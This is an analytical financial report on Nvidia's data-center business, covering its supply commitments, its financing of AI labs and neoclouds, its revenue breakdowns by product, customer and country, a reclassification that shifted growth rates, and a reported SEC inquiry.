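Nvidia has made supply commitments of $390 billion over several years to secure that supply. That is nearly twice the roughly $200 billion that products sold for $741 billion would cost it at the 72–73% gross margin it expects for fiscal 2028. The commitments support the forecast while demand holds, but Nvidia would still owe suppliers the money if customers cut back. The H20 charge was a smaller example of the loss Nvidia takes when it can't sell what it has ordered.

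### Demand that Nvidia helps to finance

Some of the demand behind these forecasts comes from customers whose purchases Nvidia helps to fund. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs, which Kress said in August were growing faster than their finances could support. She called this a small fraction of expected free cash flow over the same period (the cash left after running costs and capital spending), but the fraction depends heavily on the period chosen. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia (2026) spent $42.4 billion on shares in companies of all kinds, equal to 61% of its free cash flow.

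Nvidia also uses its credit to help customers get financing. For one lab, it agreed to support the financing of nearly 2 gigawatts of computing capacity, which would bring in almost $80 billion by its own estimate for Vera Rubin. Lenders are more willing to finance a weaker borrower when a stronger company takes on some of the risk.

Nvidia has introduced a revenue guarantee for specialist AI clouds. Lenders usually want such a company to have a long-term tenant before they finance its data center. Nvidia instead guarantees the company a minimum income by promising to pay for part of the capacity if other customers don't use it. The company can then borrow, build and buy Nvidia hardware. If rental income exceeds the minimum, Nvidia receives a share of the excess. Kress said Nvidia wasn't making loans and would be paid twice, once for the hardware and again from the rent. But Nvidia would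 have to pay out when demand for computing was weak, which is also when its own sales would be falling.

Longer payment terms are a milder form of help for customers. The amount customers owed Nvidia rose 55%, from $40.7 billion in April 2026 to $63.1 billion in July, while revenue grew 18%. Measured against sales, the average wait for payment rose from about 45 days to 60. Kress attributed this to large purchases by customers with strong credit ratings, so the risk of non-payment should be low. But revenue grew faster than the cash coming in, which is partly why free cash flow fell from $48.6 billion to $21.3 billion between the two quarters.

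Kress expected the labs that Nvidia supports financially to bring in roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. That would be about $185 billion on revenue of $741 billion. If Nvidia lost those sales and found no other buyers for the hardware, its revenue would grow about 31% instead of 75%. This is an extreme case, because the labs would buy some of the equipment without Nvidia's help and other customers would want much of the rest.

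For every $100 of revenue in fiscal 2027, customers' August forecasts pointed to demand of $200 the following year, and Nvidia expected to supply $170. About $42 of that supply would go to the labs it supports. Other customers could replace most of those purchases if the $30 of unmet demand came from them, but Nvidia hasn't said how much of it did.

Critics call these arrangements circular financing, because Nvidia supports customers who then spend the money on its products. Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, argues that this makes it harder to judge what demand would be without the support (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette Kress in the spotlight*). Estrada's article, which covers a US regulator's inquiry into Nvidia, also relays reports that Kress, the chief financial officer, raised concerns inside the company in spring 2026 about how it chose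 the borrowers and valued the guarantees. In November Kress told investors that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective in our support".

Nvidia's main reply is that its risk is limited because other customers could use the same hardware. Kress argued this in August and also said the labs' own sales were growing fast. The reuse argument is good if a single lab fails during a shortage, but much weaker if demand for AI computing falls generally, because several labs could then run into trouble just as other customers stopped expanding. Older systems may also lose value quickly, since Kress said Vera Rubin could do 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation.

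If a cloud company took over a failed lab's equipment, Nvidia could avoid a credit loss on its guarantees but still lose a sale, because the cloud company would have less need to buy new systems.

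## What do the breakdowns by product, customer and country show?

Networking's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled between early 2025 and early 2026, to about a fifth. Customers outside the largest cloud and internet companies now account for 44% of data-center sales. The breakdown by country is much less useful, because it is based on customers' addresses and the hardware often goes elsewhere.

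### Compute and networking

Until spring 2026, Nvidia split data-center revenue into networking and compute, which covers processors and the systems built around them.

| Quarter | Compute ($ billion) | Networking ($ billion) | Networking's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q1 FY2024 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 21.6% |
| Q2 FY2024 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 16.6% |
| Q3 FY2024 | 11.9 | 2.6 | 18.0% |
| Q4 FY2024 | 15.1 | 3.3 | 18.1% |
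| Q1 FY2025 | 19.4 | 3.2 | 14.1% |
| Q2 FY2025 | 22.6 | 3.7 | 14.0% |
| Q3 FY2025 | 27.6 | 3.1 | 10.2% |
| Q4 FY2025 | 32.6 | 3.0 | 8.5% |
| Q1 FY2026 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 12.7% |
| Q2 FY2026 | 33.8 | 7.3 | 17.6% |
| Q3 FY2026 | 43.0 | 8.2 | 16.0% |
| Q4 FY2026 | 51.3 | 11.0 | 17.6% |
| Q1 FY2027 | 60.4 | 14.8 | 19.7% |
| Q2 FY2027 (derived) | about 71.5 | about 17.5 | about 20% |

The April 2026 figures come from Nvidia's results for that quarter, the October 2025 compute figure from Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, and the other published figures from Nvidia's earlier results.

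The last row is an estimate because Nvidia's July 2026 release didn't split data-center revenue into compute and networking. On the August call, Nvidia said only that networking revenue had grown 18% from the previous quarter. Applying that growth to the previous quarter's $14.8 billion gives $17.5 billion for networking, which leaves $71.5 billion of the $89.0 billion total for compute. Rounding could shift either estimate by about $0.2 billion. Total data-center revenue also grew 18%, so networking's share barely changed.

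The recent rise in networking's share of data-center revenue is partly a recovery. Networking already made up 22% in early 2023, before the boom. Compute revenue then grew almost tenfold in seven quarters, while networking revenue grew a little more than threefold. Networking revenue fell slightly in the second half of fiscal 2025, when Nvidia was moving customers from eight-GPU systems to 72-GPU racks. Over the next five quarters it grew almost fivefold, while compute revenue nearly doubled.

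All the growth in data-center revenue in the July 2025 quarter came from networking. Networking revenue rose by $2.3 billion, while compute revenue fell by $0.3 billion because export rules had stopped most H20 sales. Networking's share of data-center revenue rose from 13% to 18%, partly because of the lost H20 sales. Excluding H20 sales from both quarters, the share would have risen from about 14% to 18%.

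### Why racks bring in more networking revenue

A large AI model doesn't fit on one GPU, so the GPUs that share the work have to keep exchanging intermediate results. If the links between them are slow, these expensive GPUs sit idle.

Inside a system, NVLink carries roughly ten times as much data per second to each GPU as the outside network does, but only over short distances. Customers can connect systems with InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing, and Nvidia became its main supplier by buying the networking company Mellanox in 2020. Ethernet is the usual standard for computer networks, and many companies sell switches for it. Nvidia's version, Spectrum-X, includes changes meant to prevent congestion when thousands of GPUs send data at once.

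NVLink connects eight GPUs in a typical Hopper system and 72 in an NVL72 rack, where it requires nine switch trays and thousands of copper cables. Nvidia counts NVLink as networking, and Eberly's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* lists NVLink, Spectrum-X and InfiniBand as causes of networking's growth in the October 2025 quarter. A customer who buys an NVL72 rack therefore buys Nvidia networking with it, even if another company supplies the switches between racks.

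That makes networking revenue a poor measure of how well Nvidia competes with other makers of network equipment. Nvidia doesn't publish revenue for each networking product, but the growth rates it reports show that NVLink wasn't the only one growing. According to Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), InfiniBand revenue more than quadrupled in the year to the April 2026 quarter, while networking revenue as a whole tripled. In the July quarter, Spectrum-X grew 2.6-fold, slightly faster than the derived figure of 2.4-fold for all networking.

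Nvidia doesn't regularly break down compute revenue either, but Kress has given some figures for CPUs, the general-purpose chips that work alongside GPUs. In August she said Nvidia's Grace CPU had brought in more than $5 billion over the previous 12 months, or about 2% of data-center revenue. Nvidia expected total CPU revenue, including sales of its newer Vera chip, to be nearly $20 billion this year and more than twice that in fiscal 2028. Blackwood notes that Nvidia doesn't report separate revenue figures for training and running AI models.

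### The switch to Hyperscale and ACIE

In May 2026 Nvidia stopped dividing data-center revenue by product and began dividing it by customer. "Hyperscale" covers public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. "ACIE", short for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise, covers everyone else, including neoclouds.

Nvidia said the new categories better reflected what was driving its growth. When Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore asked about the change on the May call, Huang replied that Nvidia wanted investors to understand its business better. He said AI now runs in many kinds of places, including some where regulatory or security reasons rule out a public cloud, and that many businesses want to buy a complete system instead of building one.

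The new split also helps show how much revenue comes from customers who could replace some of Nvidia's products with their own. Google, Amazon and other large cloud companies design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, so such customers account for most of hyperscale revenue but only a minority of ACIE revenue. Kress came close to saying this in August, when she described the market beyond the hyperscalers as customers with no interest in designing their own chips. The distinction is useful, but investors no longer get the networking figures, which Nvidia stopped publishing just after networking revenue had tripled in a year. Nvidia could have kept publishing both breakdowns, as it did in May.

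| Quarter | Hyperscale ($ billion) | ACIE ($ billion) | ACIE's share | Sales to the moved company (derived, $ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q1 FY2025 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 52% | 0.2 |
| Q2 FY2025 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 49% | 2.8 |
| Q3 FY2025 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 49% | 2.2 |
| Q4 FY2025 | 19.9 | 15.6 | 44% | 0.9 |
| Q1 FY2026 | 22.3 | 16.9 | 43% | 4.7 |
| Q2 FY2026 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 41% | 0.3 |
| Q3 FY2026 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 31% | 4.8 |
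| Q4 FY2026 | 42.2 | 20.1 | 32% | 8.4 |
| Q1 FY2027 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 43% | 5.2 |
| Q2 FY2027 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 45% | – |
| Q3 FY2027 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% | – |

The figures up to July 2026 are from Nvidia's revised trend sheet, and the October split is from Tunguz (2026), *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*.

ACIE revenue hardly grew between the October 2024 and October 2025 quarters, while Hyperscale revenue more than doubled. ACIE revenue then almost tripled in a year, while Hyperscale revenue grew 71%. The fast growth in data-center revenue since autumn 2025 came first from the largest cloud and internet companies, and from early 2026 it came from other customers too.

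### One company changes the growth rates

In August 2026 Nvidia moved one company from ACIE to Hyperscale and recast the earlier quarters to match, which left total data-center revenue unchanged. Nvidia didn't name the company but said its business model had changed.

Nvidia's revised figures raise Hyperscale revenue for the January 2026 quarter from $33.8 billion to $42.2 billion and lower ACIE revenue by the same amount, so sales to the reclassified customer were about $8.4 billion. The same subtraction gives $18.1 billion for all of fiscal 2026, or 9% of data-center revenue. The customer's purchases were very uneven, falling from $4.7 billion in one quarter to $0.3 billion in the next.

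The move changed the growth rates for the April 2026 quarter far more than one would expect from reclassifying a single customer:

| Sequential growth, Q1 FY2027 | As published in May | As revised in August |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hyperscale | 12% | 2% |
| ACIE | 31% | 60% |

Sales to the company fell 38% that quarter, from $8.4 billion to $5.2 billion, which lowered the growth of whichever category contained it. The table is best read without the company. Sales to the other Hyperscale customers grew 12%, and sales to the other ACIE customers grew 60%. The big cloud companies were still increasing their purchases in early 2026, though anyone who saw only the revised figures might think they had nearly stopped doing so.

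The recast probably also distorted comparisons with analysts' forecasts. S&P Global (2026) reported that Hyperscale revenue in the July quarter beat expectations by 11.7% and that ACIE revenue missed them by 4.1%. Analysts had therefore expected about $43.6 billion from Hyperscale. That is 15% above the original April figure but only 1% above the revised one, so most analysts were almost certainly using the old classification.

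If the reclassified company again bought about $5 billion of equipment in the July quarter, then under the old classification Hyperscale revenue roughly matched analysts' forecasts and ACIE revenue beat them by about 8%. This is only an illustration, because Nvidia hasn't published the company's purchases for that quarter, but the reported ACIE "miss" is weak evidence of a problem with ACIE customers.

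### What happened in the October quarter

In the October quarter, Hyperscale revenue rose by $11.4 billion and ACIE revenue by $7.2 billion, although Kress had said in August that she expected most of the growth to come from ACIE.

Tunguz, a venture capitalist, connects the small drop in ACIE's share to Nvidia's tighter terms for helping neoclouds with financing. He argues that this makes Nvidia more dependent on cloud companies that are developing rival chips. The argument makes sense as a warning about the future, but a single quarter is thin support for it. ACIE revenue still grew 18%, and its share fell by only 1.2 percentage points, or about $1.3 billion of revenue. The timing of one large customer's deliveries could easily account for that. (Tunguz also describes July's 45% as the peak, but ACIE's share was 52% in early fiscal 2025.)

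### How concentrated are the customers?

A small number of companies buy most of Nvidia's data-center products. Relatively few companies are large enough to count as hyperscale customers, and this group accounted for 56% of data-center revenue in the October 2026 quarter.

Nvidia's formal filings also list customers that provide at least 10% of revenue, without naming them. In the July 2025 quarter, two direct customers accounted for 23% and 16% of total revenue. A direct customer is whoever buys from Nvidia, often a server maker or distributor. These figures don't necessarily show how much any one cloud company bought, because a server maker may supply several cloud companies and a cloud company may buy through several server makers. Nvidia's August recast is unusually informative because it happens to show a single company's purchases over nine quarters.

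ACIE is less varied than its name suggests, as neoclouds probably account for by far the largest share of its revenue. In August Kress said that car companies had bought $8 billion of equipment for their own sites over the previous 12 months, and that financial services, manufacturing and health care together had bought $7 billion. If all of this falls within ACIE, the four industries made up about 14% of its $109 billion in revenue over that period. Nvidia said its AI cloud revenue had more than tripled in the year to April 2026. Sales for "sovereign" projects, which serve a particular country, also more than tripled in the year to July. Nvidia makes these sales mainly through regional neoclouds.

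The customer split also understates how much the largest technology companies depend on Nvidia's hardware. Kress said hyperscalers were renting computing power from neoclouds to supplement their own data centers. Nvidia records the neoclouds' equipment as an ACIE sale even if a hyperscaler ends up using it. AI labs' use of Nvidia hardware is just as hard to identify in the figures. Anthropic, for example, gets Nvidia computing power through the public clouds of Amazon and Microsoft and through the neocloud CoreWeave.

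### Revenue by country

Nvidia's geographic table covers the whole company, and until mid-2025 Nvidia assigned each sale to the place where the customer was billed. This made Singapore look like one of its largest markets. *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts Singapore's revenue for the July 2025 quarter at $10.2 billion, which was 22% of the total and 81% more than a year earlier.

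Nvidia said in its filings that customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing and that it almost always shipped the products elsewhere. In fiscal 2025 it billed 18% of its revenue to Singapore, but shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue. Colette Kress, Nvidia's CFO, said in August 2025 that more than 99% of the data-center compute revenue billed to Singapore was for customers based in the US.

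In the October 2025 quarter Nvidia began assigning revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and the table no longer listed Singapore, only the United States, Taiwan, China and "Other". If an American cloud company is billed in Singapore for computers it installs in Malaysia, Nvidia used to count the sale under Singapore and now counts it under the United States. Neither method shows that the computers are in Malaysia. The new method is better for seeing which countries' companies are buying, but that is still uncertain. Taiwan probably remains on the list because its server makers buy Nvidia's parts and build them into machines for foreign customers.

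The change attracted attention in November 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that was one of Nvidia's largest buyers in Asia. The US is investigating whether Megaspeed broke export rules by sending Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that American officials inspected the company in person in June 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list that month, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Rogelberg.

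Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that no one can tell from public information whether concerns about Megaspeed led to the reporting change. Nvidia didn't answer Rogelberg's question about it. The change also followed less closely than it first appears, since Nvidia still published the Singapore figure in August 2025, two months after it reportedly blocked Megaspeed. Whatever the reason, outsiders can no longer track that figure, which had been growing quickly.

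### The SEC inquiry

Several news organisations reported in November 2026 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US rules on company accounts, is investigating Nvidia's accounting practices. The Wall Street Journal couldn't establish the precise focus, and the SEC told Estrada that it doesn't comment on whether an investigation exists. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* cites a New York Times report that the inquiry is at an early stage, and adds that it could end without charges.

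An inquiry isn't a finding of wrongdoing. Estrada discusses both the Singapore change and Nvidia's support for customers' loans, but doesn't report that the SEC is examining either. Moving sales between countries doesn't affect total revenue, but loan guarantees can, because a company that guarantees a customer's debt may have to subtract the value of the guarantee from the revenue it records on the sale.

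Nvidia has not announced a restatement of any revenue figure. A restatement corrects an error in published accounts, while a recast only moves revenue between categories. Nvidia's November release repeated the totals it had originally reported for the October 2025 and July 2026 quarters.
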